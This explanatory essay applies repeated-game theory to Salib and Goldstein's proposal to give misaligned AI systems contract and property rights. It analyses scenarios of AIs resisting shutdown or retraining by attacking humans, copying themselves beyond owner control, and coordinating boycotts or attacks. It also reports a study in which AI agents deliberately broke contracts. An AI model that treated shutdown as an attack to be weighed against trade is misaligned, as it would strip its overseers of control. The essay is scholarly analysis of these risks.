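# The shadow of the future in repeated trade between humans and AI systems

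## What game are humans and AI systems said to be playing?

The shadow of the future is a term from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It means the effect that expected future dealings have on what a player does now. A supplier who hopes to sell to the same customer for years has a reason to deliver good stock today, and that reason weakens once either of them plans to stop trading.

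In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein apply this reasoning to relations between people and advanced AI systems. They argue that under present law, humans and AI systems with goals of their own would each do best by trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other. They propose giving such systems the private law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They expect that many small trades would then be worth more to both sides than one attack. The abstract of their 2024 draft described humans and AIs as "trapped in a prisoner's dilemma" by default, which they softened to "likely" trapped in the published version.

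### The AI systems in question

The argument covers only AI systems with three features: goals that conflict with human goals, the ability to reason strategically, and moderate power.

For Salib and Goldstein, an AI system has a goal if its actions tend to bring about certain states of the world, and it is misaligned if humans do not want those states. Having a goal in this sense implies nothing about consciousness or feeling. They expect misalignment because developers instill goals indirectly, by rewarding behavior during training, and many different goals can fit the same rewards. In one well-known case, developers rewarded an AI for hitting objects along the course of a boat-racing video game. The AI learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same objects repeatedly, and never finished the race.

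Strategic reasoning is the ability to predict what others will decide and to plan accordingly. An AI system with an unwanted goal might pose little danger if it lacked this ability, since it would not foresee that its owners would want to switch it off. If it could reason strategically, it could take precautions, such as copying itself to computers its owners do not control.

Power needs more care, because it fixes the range of cases to which the argument applies. Salib and Goldstein distinguish three levels:

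- **Low power.** Humans can reliably control the system, however badly its goals clash with theirs. Salib and Goldstein put the systems of early 2026 here, and give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which its owner could turn off at once.
- **Moderate power.** The system has roughly human-level ability, with wide margins on both sides. It stands some chance of escaping human control, but an all-out fight could also go badly for it.
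- **High power.** The system could reliably overpower humanity. It may need nothing from people and run no risk in attacking them.

A system's level of power depends on its position relative to humans as well as on its intelligence. Salib and Goldstein allow that even a superintelligent system might not be highly powerful if people still had something worth trading for. They concentrate on moderately powerful systems because law can do little to constrain a system that people cannot hurt, and people have little need to bargain with one that cannot resist. They also expect moderately powerful systems to be typical in the short and medium term.

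### The starting matrix

Salib and Goldstein model humans as one player and AIs as another, much as theorists of war treat each state as a single actor. They argue that millions of copies of one AI system, with identical goals and the ability to coordinate, would behave much like one agent. Treating humans as one player is harder to defend. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that an AI company would receive the benefits of shutting down a misaligned system while the risk of retaliation would fall mostly on everyone else, so different humans would face different payoffs.

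Each player can either attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other player. For humans, this includes shutting the AI down, retraining it to have different goals, or taking total control of it; for the AI, it includes anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. Ignoring means leaving the other player alone and pursuing one's own aims. Attacks in the model are all or nothing, because a limited attack invites a counterattack. For example, an AI that killed a single executive to avoid shutdown would then face a much larger coalition of humans.

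The payoffs are as follows, with the AIs' payoff first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs expect humans to attack, attacking yields the AIs 1,000 and ignoring yields 0. If they expect peace, attacking yields 5,000 and ignoring yields 3,000. Attacking is therefore a dominant strategy for the AIs, meaning that it is better than the alternative whatever humans do. The payoff matrix is symmetrical, so attacking is dominant for humans too.

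A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual attack is an equilibrium because a player who alone switched to peace would drop from 1,000 to 0. It is the only one, since either side can gain 2,000 by attacking from mutual peace, and the victim of a one-sided attack can gain 1,000 by fighting back. Two players who follow their own interests therefore get 1,000 each, although mutual peace would have given them 3,000 each.

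Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two prisoners must each decide whether to inform or stay silent without knowing the other's choice. Two scientists at the RAND Corporation devised the game around 1950. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are Salib and Goldstein's figures divided by a thousand. Under his definition, a player must do best by attacking a peaceful opponent, next best under mutual peace, worse under mutual attack, and worst when attacked without fighting back. Mutual peace must also beat the average of the best and worst payoffs, so that the players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other. Salib and Goldstein's figures meet this condition, since mutual peace yields 3,000 and the average is 2,500, though the condition hardly matters when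 a single attack ends play.

Salib and Goldstein describe mutual attack as the worst possible result for everyone involved. It does produce the lowest total for the two sides, 2,000, compared with 5,000 after a one-sided attack and 6,000 in peace. But the worst result for either player is to keep the peace and be attacked, which leaves that player with 0. A player who expects an attack therefore does better by attacking too.

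The figures rest on three assumptions. First, an attacker can gain by taking resources the other side would have used. Second, attacks destroy value. A one-sided attack destroys 1,000 of the 6,000 available in peace, and mutual attack destroys 4,000. Third, offense has the advantage over defense, so a player does better attacking than absorbing an attack.

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma and attribute its payoffs to current law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property, with neither rights nor duties. A company may therefore shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from the company's, and it can count on the state's help. An AI that foresees this has little more to lose by attacking first, and it could gain control of whatever survives. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the starting conflict might instead be an assurance game, in which each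 side prefers peace if it expects peace from the other, or a game of chicken, in which mutual attack is the worst outcome for both. They use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three to escape.

If the players meet only once, their best choice depends only on how the payoffs rank. Attack is still dominant when Salib and Goldstein replace 5,000 with 3,999 in a variant of the matrix. The exact size of the payoffs starts to matter when a player has to weigh an attack now against peaceful trade over a long period.

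### Repeated games and the value of later gains

In a one-shot game, the players meet once. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, and each can base its move on what the other did before. A repeated game may have a last round that both players can foresee, go on indefinitely, or stop at a time nobody can predict.

The choice between attacking and ignoring is one-shot in the sense that a successful attack leaves nobody to play against, whereas trade leaves both parties able to trade again. Salib and Goldstein therefore compare the one large game with a long series of small exchanges, each worth 3 to each side once courts enforce the contracts. They calculate that, if neither side prefers earlier gains to later ones, each side's total passes 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges.

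Axelrod gives two reasons why the future counts for less than the present. Players tend to value a payoff less the longer they must wait for it, and there is always some chance that they will not meet again, because people move away, change jobs, die or go bankrupt.

The discount factor (δ) captures the cost of waiting. It is what a payoff one round later is worth now, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and a patient player has a δ near 1. Suppose that each round of trade is worth 3, beginning now and going on for ever. The next round's 3 is worth 3δ today, the 3 after that is worth 3δ², and so on. The trade value (V), meaning the discounted sum of all the gains a player expects from continued trade, is then

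V = 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + …

Multiplying every term by δ gives

δV = 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + …

which is the same series without its first 3. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves V − δV = 3, and so

V = 3/(1 − δ).

The endless stream is worth 30 at δ = 0.9 and 300 at δ = 0.99. This small increase in patience multiplies the value by ten because distant rounds begin to count. A payment of 3 due a hundred rounds from now is worth less than 0.0001 today at δ = 0.9, but about 1.1 at δ = 0.99. The total stays finite for any δ below 1, however long the trading goes on.

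Axelrod's other reason, the chance of not meeting again, enters the same formula. The ending risk (h) is the chance, in each round, that the exchange stops for outside reasons. A player receives the next round's payoff only with probability 1 − h, so its present value is δ(1 − h) times its face value, and this product replaces δ in the formula. In the course slides *Infinitely Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham present impatience and the chance of stopping as equivalent interpretations of the same number. If a player cares about the future exactly as much as the present but faces an ending risk of 0.1, the exchange lasts ten rounds on average. At 3 per round, it is worth 30, the same value that an impatient player with δ = 0.9 puts on a stream that never stops. Impatience and ending risk also compound. A player with δ = 0.99 values the stream at 300 if there is no ending risk,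 but at only about 50 if the ending risk is 0.05.

Experimenters rely on this equivalence because they cannot run an endless game in a laboratory. In the standard design that Frechette and Yuksel (2016) describe, the match continues after each round with a fixed, known probability and otherwise ends. They tested whether people respond to a risk of stopping as they do to shrinking payoffs, which the mathematical equivalence does not guarantee.

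Players who may meet again have to consider how today's move will affect later ones. In this way, Axelrod wrote, the future can "cast a shadow back upon the present." One of his examples is trench warfare in the First World War, where soldiers often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same. He attributed this to the static front, which kept the same small units facing each other for long periods.

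Another of his cases, the US Congress, allows a rough estimate of the ending risk. Turnover at each two-year election fell from about 40 percent in the republic's first forty years to about 20 percent or less by the time he wrote. If each two-year term counts as a round and members leave independently of one another, the chance that at least one of two given members leaves, ending their dealings, fell from about 64 percent to 36 percent or less per round.

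In a later short version of the book, Axelrod makes a "sufficiently large shadow" a condition of stable cooperation. This requires a large enough chance of meeting again, which corresponds to h, and not too much discounting of the next meeting, which corresponds to δ.

Axelrod assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or walk away, so a player who cheats in one round must face the other's response in the next. In Salib and Goldstein's games, a successful attack eliminates the opponent, so the attacker faces no later response and gives up only the trade that would have followed. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.99 and no risk of the game ending, that trade is worth 300 at 3 per round, while attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 at once.

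## What do enforceable contracts change, and what do they leave to patience?

The figure of 3 per round holds only if both sides keep their bargains. If the buyer pays in advance, a self-interested seller does best to keep both the money and the goods, and a self-interested buyer who receives the goods first has the same incentive not to pay. Salib and Goldstein call this problem the "goods game" and argue that contract law solves it.

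### The goods game

The table gives the payoffs with and without a court to enforce the contract. The buyer's payoff comes first.

| Buyer | Seller | Without courts | With courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Does not pay | Delivers | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Pays | Does not deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Does not pay | Does not deliver | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without courts, the game is another prisoner's dilemma. If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 5 by not paying and 3 by paying. If the seller does not deliver, the buyer gets 1 by not paying and 0 by paying. The buyer therefore does better by cheating whatever the seller does, and the same reasoning applies to the seller. Both can foresee this, so they do not bargain, and each ends up with 1. Unlike mutual attack, this outcome destroys nothing, but both sides miss a trade that would have given them 3 each.

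A contract lets the victim of cheating sue. Salib and Goldstein assume that the court awards expectation damages, usually the agreed price, and that the lawsuit costs both sides something. A buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay then ends up with 2 instead of 5, while the seller gets 2 instead of 0. Performing the contract now yields 3 rather than 2 if the other party performs, and 2 rather than 1 if the other party cheats. Since performing is better either way, neither party has a reason to cheat, and neither has to sue. Both would also agree in advance to accept the court's authority, because each can expect 3 with a court and only 1 without.

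### Patience as a substitute for courts

Two parties who expect to keep dealing with each other can sometimes trade honestly without a court. Suppose both follow grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats once, then never again. Honest trade is worth 3/(1 − δ) to each of them. A player who cheats gets 5 now, but only 1 in every later round. Those later rounds are worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Honesty is therefore at least as good as cheating if

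3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Honest trade is worth more than cheating when the discount factor δ is 0.6 (7.5 versus 6.5), but less when δ is 0.4 (5 versus about 5.7).

The threat to stop cooperating is credible because cheating is each player's best reply to a partner who cheats. The pair of strategies is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that it is a Nash equilibrium from every point the game can reach.

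Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, prove a general version of this condition for contracts between AI agents. Both parties can sustain compliance if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from breaching while the other side complies, R is the payoff when both comply, and P is the payoff when both breach. If the parties' payoffs differ, the higher of their two thresholds applies. The proof assumes that the parties deal with each other forever and that both learn of every breach for certain.

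Courts reduce T from 5 to 2, less than the 3 from honest trade. The fraction becomes negative, so any δ satisfies the condition, and even a player with δ = 0, who cares nothing about the future, will keep the bargain.

Salib and Goldstein assume that the court always acts, but their payoffs can also be used to model an unreliable court. If the court corrects a breach with probability p, someone who cheats an honest partner expects 5 − 3p. This is less than the 3 from honest trade when p is above two-thirds, so honest trade then requires no patience. With a less reliable court, the required δ is (2 − 3p)/(4 − 3p), which is 0.5 with no court, about 0.33 if the court corrects a third of breaches, and 0.2 if it corrects half.

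Patience makes honest trade possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to cheat in every round, cheating is the best choice for both, however patient they are. A reliable court also removes this problem, because it makes honest trade the best choice whatever each side expects of the other.

### Why no court can enforce a promise not to attack

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AIs cannot solve the larger conflict the same way, by signing a contract not to attack each other. Damages deter cheating because the court still exists after the breach and can make the cheater pay. A successful AI attack would leave no working courts, and perhaps no humans to sue, while a successful human attack would destroy or disempower the AIs that could have brought the claim. Either way, the attacker would keep the 5,000. More generally, neither side can credibly promise not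 to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce its promises.

Ordinary contracts do not have this problem, because the courts would still be there to hear the case if either side broke the agreement. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. Under present law, however, the human customer could refuse to pay without penalty, and the AI's owner could take whatever the AI had earned, forbid the deal, or threaten to delete the system.

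This is why Salib and Goldstein pair the right to make contracts with other private law rights. Without property rights, an AI could not keep its earnings. Without the right to sue for harm, it would have no protection against people who threatened to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Property rights help humans too, since a court can collect damages only from a party that owns something.

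### Small trades and one large attack

Salib and Goldstein then combine the two games. In each round, each player can attack, cheat on a trade or perform it. If neither attacks, both receive the small payoffs of the goods game and play again. If either attacks, both receive the large payoffs of the original conflict and the game ends. Courts have made performing better than cheating, so each player chooses between attacking and trading honestly. As before, the AIs' payoff comes first.

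| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | V, V |

V is the trade value, which rises with δ. Salib and Goldstein write "more than 5,000" in this cell because they leave out discounting and let the exchange run long enough. If V is above 5,000, a player who expects peaceful trade does best to trade, but one who expects an attack still does best to attack. The game is now an assurance game with two equilibria, mutual trade and mutual attack.

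Courts therefore change less here than in the goods game, where they cut the payoff to cheating from 5 to 2. The payoff to attacking a peaceful opponent is still 5,000, so whether an attack is worthwhile depends on V, and thus on patience.

### What courts add for patient players

With these numbers, V reaches 5,000 only if δ is above 0.999, while honest trade without courts requires a δ of only 0.5. A player patient enough never to attack is therefore patient enough to trade honestly without a court. Honest trade yields 3 per round with or without a court, so the court does not change V. If two such players trust each other and each can see everything the other does, courts do not help keep the peace in this model.

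In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Salib why reputation would not be enough without enforceable contracts. Most companies hope to sell again, and a customer they cheat can complain in public. Lawsuits often cost more than the amount at stake. Filan had recently had a phone stolen in Britain and did not expect to pursue the thief, because that would have cost more than the phone was worth. This is a difficulty for a proposal built on many small trades, because people are least likely to go to court over small claims.

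Salib agreed that the economy would work much worse without reputation, but argued that reputation builds on law. He asked Filan to imagine Apple with no legal standing. It could not sue if a large customer broke a contract, the people with its bank passwords emptied its accounts, or someone threatened to burn down its headquarters unless it handed over 10,000 iPhones. Salib said some commerce might survive on reputation, but such systems tend to be small, close communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. Someone who pays an unfamiliar merchant $6,000 for a home battery relies on both the merchant's ratings and the ability to sue.

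**Trade among strangers.** The threshold of 0.5 applies to two parties who may meet again. If a buyer and seller will certainly never meet again, the ending risk (h) is 1, so δ(1 − h) is zero however patient they are, and only a court or some wider reputation can keep them honest. Salib and Goldstein's model has no strangers because it has only one human player and one AI player. Courts become useful once the model includes billions of people and many AI systems with separate interests. If the copies of an AI system acted as one agent, they would share a single reputation and need courts less.

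Salib and Goldstein answer a related objection based on the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law*, which describes how neighbors settle disputes through informal norms with little help from law. Taken to its extreme, this view implies that AIs will gain private law rights in practice without legal reform, because trading with them is so valuable. They reply that Ellickson limits his claim to small communities whose members deal with each other often, whereas an economy of advanced AIs would be large, complex and impersonal. They add that individuals follow existing law even when a different rule would benefit everyone. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract against the written law, and a company is unlikely to give an obsolete AI system its own bank account unless the law requires it.

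*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) argues that reputation can keep traders honest even if any particular pair rarely meets, as long as traders know how each has treated others. But nobody in a large community can keep track of everyone else's behavior. In the paper's account, the private judges who enforced commercial law before the rise of the state made reputation effective again with much less information. On this view, courts help patience sustain honest trade, but traders still need some patience. Reliable, easily obtained records of how each AI system had behaved could do part of the judges' job.

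Monitoring is also hard when a trader can fail to deliver through bad luck. In Sajja and colleagues' simulated supply contract, only the supplier can see ingredient prices, spoilage and losses in transit. The customer sees a short delivery but not its cause. Under grim trigger, a customer who mistakes bad luck for cheating permanently ends honest trade, and each side's payoff drops from 3 to 1 per round.

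In the combined game, such a mistake could lead to war. A player just patient enough to value honest trade at 5,000 would value the remaining rounds at only about 1,667 after the breakdown, so attacking a peaceful opponent would now yield more. A court would limit the damage, because each side loses 1 in a lawsuit and trade can then resume. Players could also reduce the danger by using a more forgiving strategy than grim trigger.

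**A larger volume of trade.** Without courts, people can protect themselves by exchanging goods and money at the same moment, but Salib and Goldstein note that this severely limits the deals they can make. They could not pay in advance for a year of research, for example. If traders without courts attempted only a tenth of the exchanges they would otherwise make, the value of trade would fall from 10,000 to 1,000, well below the 5,000 from an attack. This effect matters most to the argument about peace because it explains how courts could raise V itself. Salib and Goldstein expect contract rights to enable "many billions of agreements," but they do not estimate how many would happen anyway.

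Law could also help by changing what each side expects. Since the combined game has two equilibria, Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would signal that humans intend to trade. They favor doing this early, while humans could still control AI systems and keep everything those systems produce. Giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice, and so more convincing than a promise. In a footnote, however, they concede that humans might gain more from bargaining with weak AIs than from dominating them. In that case humans would sacrifice nothing by granting rights, though doing so would still show that they expected to gain from trade.

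### How AI agents behave without a court

Sajja and colleagues also tested whether AI agents keep their contracts when nobody enforces them. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and told each model to maximize its own payoff. In the main setting, a customer and a caterer carried out a contract over eleven weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. The models could not renegotiate, and they played 4,860 games against simple programs with fixed strategies.

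One of these programs kept the contract until the other side broke it. Against this cooperative partner, the models breached in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. The models broke easy contracts as consistently as hard ones, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, the researchers classed about 94 percent of customers' breaches and 56 percent of suppliers' breaches as deliberate.

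The rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent when Sajja and colleagues told the models not to breach first or gave them institutional incentives, such as the prospect of dealing with the same partner again. The shadow of the future predicts the drop under these incentives, although the models may also have taken the added text as a hint about how to behave. The models also earned less when they were more honest. With both additions, their payoffs as suppliers fell well below those of the program that kept its contracts. The original instruction was to maximize payoff, so the high rates under it reflect self-interested play and may overstate how often the same models would cheat under ordinary instructions.

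In some cases an agent could be trustworthy without courts or repeated dealings. Sajja and colleagues consider an agent that can commit to a plan and carry it out even when it would gain by breaking it. If others can see the plan before they sign, for instance by simulating the agent, they will refuse to deal with one that plans to exploit them. The agent then does best to plan to comply, and to retaliate only if the other side cheats. But a partner may still accept a deal while expecting a small breach, if the deal is better than nothing. Retaliation also does little against a breach late in the contract, when few payments or deliveries are left to withhold. The researchers conclude that outside incentives may still be necessary to prevent these smaller breaches.

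### Who makes humans keep honoring AI claims?

The goods game assumes a neutral court. In practice, humans would be one of the two players and would also write the laws, run the courts and command the police. If they stopped enforcing AIs' contracts or confiscated AIs' property, the AIs would have no higher authority to appeal to.

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would keep enforcing these rights because trade would be worth more to them than confiscation. Their examples are foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship, whose contracts American courts enforce although neither group has full political rights. Few governments tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, since that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. The comparison is limited because a foreign company's home government may be able to retaliate on its behalf.

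Foreign merchants in medieval Europe are a closer parallel, since they could expect little military or political help from home. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast studied them in a 1994 paper, and Greif restates the model in the chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. A ruler who wanted foreign trade could promise to protect visiting merchants, but could rob them once they arrived. A merchant's natural response was to threaten never to return, the same threat that sustains honest trade under grim trigger.

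In the model, a city taxes the merchants who visit and spends part of the tax on protecting them. Total trade rises with the number of merchants until it reaches a peak, which Greif calls the efficient volume. Near the peak, one merchant more or less makes almost no difference to total trade. The city can therefore save money by refusing to protect a few merchants, and it loses almost no future tax if they stay away. Greif proves that no degree of patience can sustain honest trade at this volume if only the victims retaliate. The result is the same if news of the abuse reaches several times as many merchants as the city cheated, because the city can still cheat a group small enough to keep the lost tax negligible.

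This result limits the use of the folk theorem, the family of results showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. A patient ruler cares about future income, but losing a single merchant barely affects it.

A boycott by all the merchants changes the calculation, because the city then risks losing its whole income from trade. Let τ be the tax on each unit of trade and c the cost of protecting it. In Greif's chapter, the city has no reason to cheat if

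c ≤ (τ − c) × δ/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to δ ≥ c/τ. If protection costs half of the tax, a δ of 0.5 is enough. Patience works again once the merchants act together.

Medieval merchants used such boycotts. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily raised the tariff on a group of Jewish merchants, the Maghribi traders, from 5 to 10 percent. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year the ruler withdrew the increase. In 1360, after an embargo by the Hansa, an alliance of German trading towns, Bruges came to terms and granted the merchants detailed written privileges.

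Boycotts are hard to maintain, however. When most merchants stay away, the few who remain become valuable, so the ruler has good reason to treat them well. This tempts merchants to break the boycott. Greif concludes that merchant guilds had to coordinate boycotts and punish members who ignored them. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, disagree that punishment was necessary, arguing that guilds needed to restrict their membership but not police it. *Social capital and collusion* questions whether the guilds benefited society at all, and models them as colluding with rulers.

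AIs could face the same difficulty as the merchants. Suppose a government seized one AI system's property and continued to trade with the rest. If the other systems could do the same work, humans would lose almost nothing when the victim stopped trading, so its threat to withdraw would not deter even patient humans. Salib and Goldstein's model avoids this problem by treating all AIs as one player, in effect assuming that they would all retaliate together. Copies of a single system with the same goals might do so, but rival systems from different companies would be tempted to take over the victim's business.

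AIs that could organize a boycott might also be able to coordinate an attack. Salib and Goldstein warn that private law rights might stop promoting human safety if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves. Medieval merchants posed less of a threat to their hosts. Greif notes that defenders had the military advantage at the time, so merchants relied mainly on withholding trade, whereas in Salib and Goldstein's matrix, the attacker has the advantage.

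People who profit from trading with AIs could also help protect AIs' legal claims, because they would lose business if courts stopped enforcing those claims. But their losses might not be enough to stop confiscation. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants could not collect debts from a Portuguese merchant in prison and became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. The seizures damaged the country's commerce, but the Inquisition used the proceeds to find more victims, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

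## How patient must both sides be for trade to beat attack?

Salib and Goldstein calculate that trade beats attacking a peaceful opponent after 1,667 rounds, when each side has gained 5,001 from trade, compared with 5,000 from attacking. This calculation leaves out discounting, which they say in a footnote would generally just increase the number of rounds needed. That is true for very patient players, but if players are less patient, trade never becomes worth more than attack, however many rounds they play.

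### The ceiling on the value of trade

Because the trade value V cannot exceed 3/(1 − δ), trade is worth at least as much as an attack only if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5,000.

This means that 1 − δ can be at most 3/5,000, or 0.0006, and so

δ ≥ 0.9994.

The first N rounds of trade are worth 3(1 − δᴺ)/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.9995, this sum stays below 6,000 however long trade continues, and it passes 5,000 after 3,583 rounds, when δᴺ drops below one-sixth. That is more than twice Salib and Goldstein's figure. The table shows how quickly the number of rounds needed grows as patience falls.

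| δ | Ceiling on V | Rounds needed to pass 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.99941 | 5,085 | 6,938 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | never passes |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never passes |

At a δ of 0.999, a player values all future trade at 3,000, the same as the payoff for mutual peace in the original matrix. The combined game of trade and attack then has the same four payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma that contract rights were supposed to remove, so attack is again the dominant strategy.

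A player might also think of trading for a while and attacking later. Trading for N rounds and then attacking a peaceful opponent is worth

(1 − δᴺ) × V + δᴺ × 5,000,

which is a weighted average of V and 5,000. If V is above 5,000, a delayed attack is worse than permanent trade. If V is below 5,000, a delayed attack is worse than an immediate one. The comparison between V and 5,000 therefore settles the matter whatever the timing.

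The threshold is also the same in every round, because V counts only future payoffs. A player deciding whether to attack in round 1,668 already has the 5,001 it earned from trade and would normally keep it, since an attack does not undo past vaccinations or computations. For trade to beat attack, a player who does not discount must therefore expect about 1,667 more rounds each time it considers attacking, not just 1,667 in total. In Salib and Goldstein's model, by contrast, an attack at any point fixes a player's total payoff at the figure in the matrix, so an attacker in effect gives up everything it has earned so far. A long history of trade would then deter attack by itself. War might well destroy some of the wealth that trade had built up, but it is hard to see why the attacker would lose all of its past gains. The choice between these two ways of counting matters most when the players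 can foresee a last round.

The ending risk h tightens the requirement, because δ(1 − h) replaces δ in the formula. For a perfectly patient player, V is 3/h, so trade beats attack only if h is at most 0.0006 per round. At that risk the exchange lasts 1,667 rounds on average, which matches Salib and Goldstein's number. For a player who also discounts, impatience (1 − δ) and ending risk (h) can add up to only about 0.0006. A player with a δ of 0.9997 can therefore tolerate an ending risk of about 0.0003.

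### From rounds to years

Whether a δ of 0.9994 is a demanding requirement depends on how long a round lasts. Suppose a player discounts at 5 percent a year, so that a payoff of 1.05 next year is worth 1 today. With n rounds in a year, δ is 1.05 to the power of −1/n. The next table gives the value of trade at 3 per round for rounds of different lengths, and the highest yearly discount rate at which that trade would still be worth 5,000.

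| Length of a round | δ at 5 percent a year | V at 5 percent a year | Highest rate at which V reaches 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.9524 | 63 | 0.06 percent |
| Month | 0.9959 | 739 | 0.7 percent |
| Week | 0.9991 | about 3,200 | 3.2 percent |
| Day | 0.9999 | about 22,400 | 24.5 percent |

A player whose attitude to the future stays the same would keep the peace if it traded every day but attack if it traded every week. More frequent trade also lets a player tolerate a higher risk that the exchange will end. A perfectly patient player can accept about a 20 percent chance per year of that happening if it trades daily, but only about 3 percent if it trades weekly.

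These differences come from the volume of trade. A daily trader gains 1,095 a year and a weekly trader 156. If the yearly gain stays at 1,095, the number of trades it is split into hardly matters. A single trade at the start of each year gives a V of about 23,000, slightly more than the 22,400 to 22,500 from weekly or daily trades, because the whole gain arrives early. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, trade spread over the year has to bring each side about 244 a year, or roughly 5 percent of the prize, to beat an attack.

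Salib and Goldstein argue that contracts break one large contest into many small bargains, each of which a court can enforce, and that these bargains create new wealth. Only the new wealth makes an attack less tempting. Dividing the same trade into smaller pieces does not reduce the temptation, though it may well make the bargains easier to enforce.

Smaller trades do help when the danger is ordinary cheating and there is no court. Suppose a very impatient trader values a payoff next year at only 0.4 of the same payoff now. Honest trade in the goods game requires a δ of at least 0.5, so this trader would cheat on yearly deliveries. With monthly deliveries, the trader's δ rises to about 0.93 per round, and honesty becomes worthwhile. Shorter rounds reduce the gain from cheating along with the gain from honest trade, because a cheater keeps only one month's goods. They don't reduce the gain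 from attack, because an attacker takes the whole 5,000 regardless of the size of the trades.

Economists who study changing environments also distinguish shorter rounds from greater patience. In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) shorten the rounds of a game while holding fixed the players' discount rate per unit of time and the pace at which circumstances change. The discount factor per round then approaches 1, although the players are no more patient.

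The ceiling on V assumes that every exchange is worth 3 forever. Salib and Goldstein expect the two sides to grow richer the longer they trade, and this growth could make their footnote correct. If the gain per exchange rose by 3 percent a year, a weekly trader with a 5 percent discount rate would value trade at about 8,100 instead of 3,200. If the gain rose by 5 percent a year, matching the discount rate, V would have no ceiling, and enough rounds of trade would always be worth more than a fixed prize. But the prize would probably grow too, since there would be more to seize in a richer world. If the prize and the gains from trade grow at the same pace, a V that is below the prize today will stay below it in every later round.

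### How the payoffs move the threshold

For a gain of g per round and a prize of A, the condition for trade to beat attack is

δ ≥ 1 − g/A.

Multiplying the gain per round by ten, to 30, lowers the required δ from 0.9994 to 0.994. Weekly trade at a 5 percent discount rate would then be worth about 32,000, more than six times the prize.

Salib and Goldstein use a much more favorable ratio in their appendix, where honest trade brings 4 per round and an attack on a peaceful opponent brings 10. They chose small numbers so that three rounds of trade, worth 12, would be enough to beat an attack. With these payoffs, players who trade forever need a δ of at least 0.6 only. Salib and Goldstein write that slight changes to the payoffs only change how many rounds are needed for cooperation. But when players discount the future, changing the payoffs can also determine whether any number of rounds is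 enough.

The prize of 5,000 reflects an assumption that attackers have a large advantage. Elsewhere in the article, Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win, so each can expect 40 percent of the total. If the total is the 6,000 available under mutual peace, war would be worth 2,400 to each side, and the required δ would fall to 0.99875.

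The combined game may also undervalue peace. In the original matrix, a player at peace gets 3,000 without trading, by pursuing its own aims. Salib and Goldstein leave the "ignore" move out of the combined game, which removes the 3,000, so peace is worth only what trade brings in. If peaceful traders also kept the 3,000, trade would have to supply only the remaining 2,000. That would take 667 rounds without discounting, or a δ of at least 0.9985 with it. Weekly trade at a 5 percent discount rate is worth about 3,200, which would then be enough to keep the peace.

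So far both sides have gained equally, but the price of each exchange determines how they divide the gains. Suppose the total gain is still 6 per round, but one side gets 5 and the other gets 1. The side that gets 5 needs a δ of only 0.999, while the other needs 0.9998. If both sides are equally patient, an even split makes peace easiest to keep.

The less patient side needs a larger share. A player with a δ of 0.9992 must receive at least 4 per round to prefer trade, which leaves 2 for its partner. The partner will accept that only if its δ is at least 0.9996. A patient side can therefore keep an impatient one from attacking by offering it better terms, as long as the two values of 1 − δ add up to no more than 0.0012. Above that, no division of the gains keeps both sides peaceful. One side will do best to attack whatever happens, and the other, foreseeing this, will do best to attack too,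 however patient it is.

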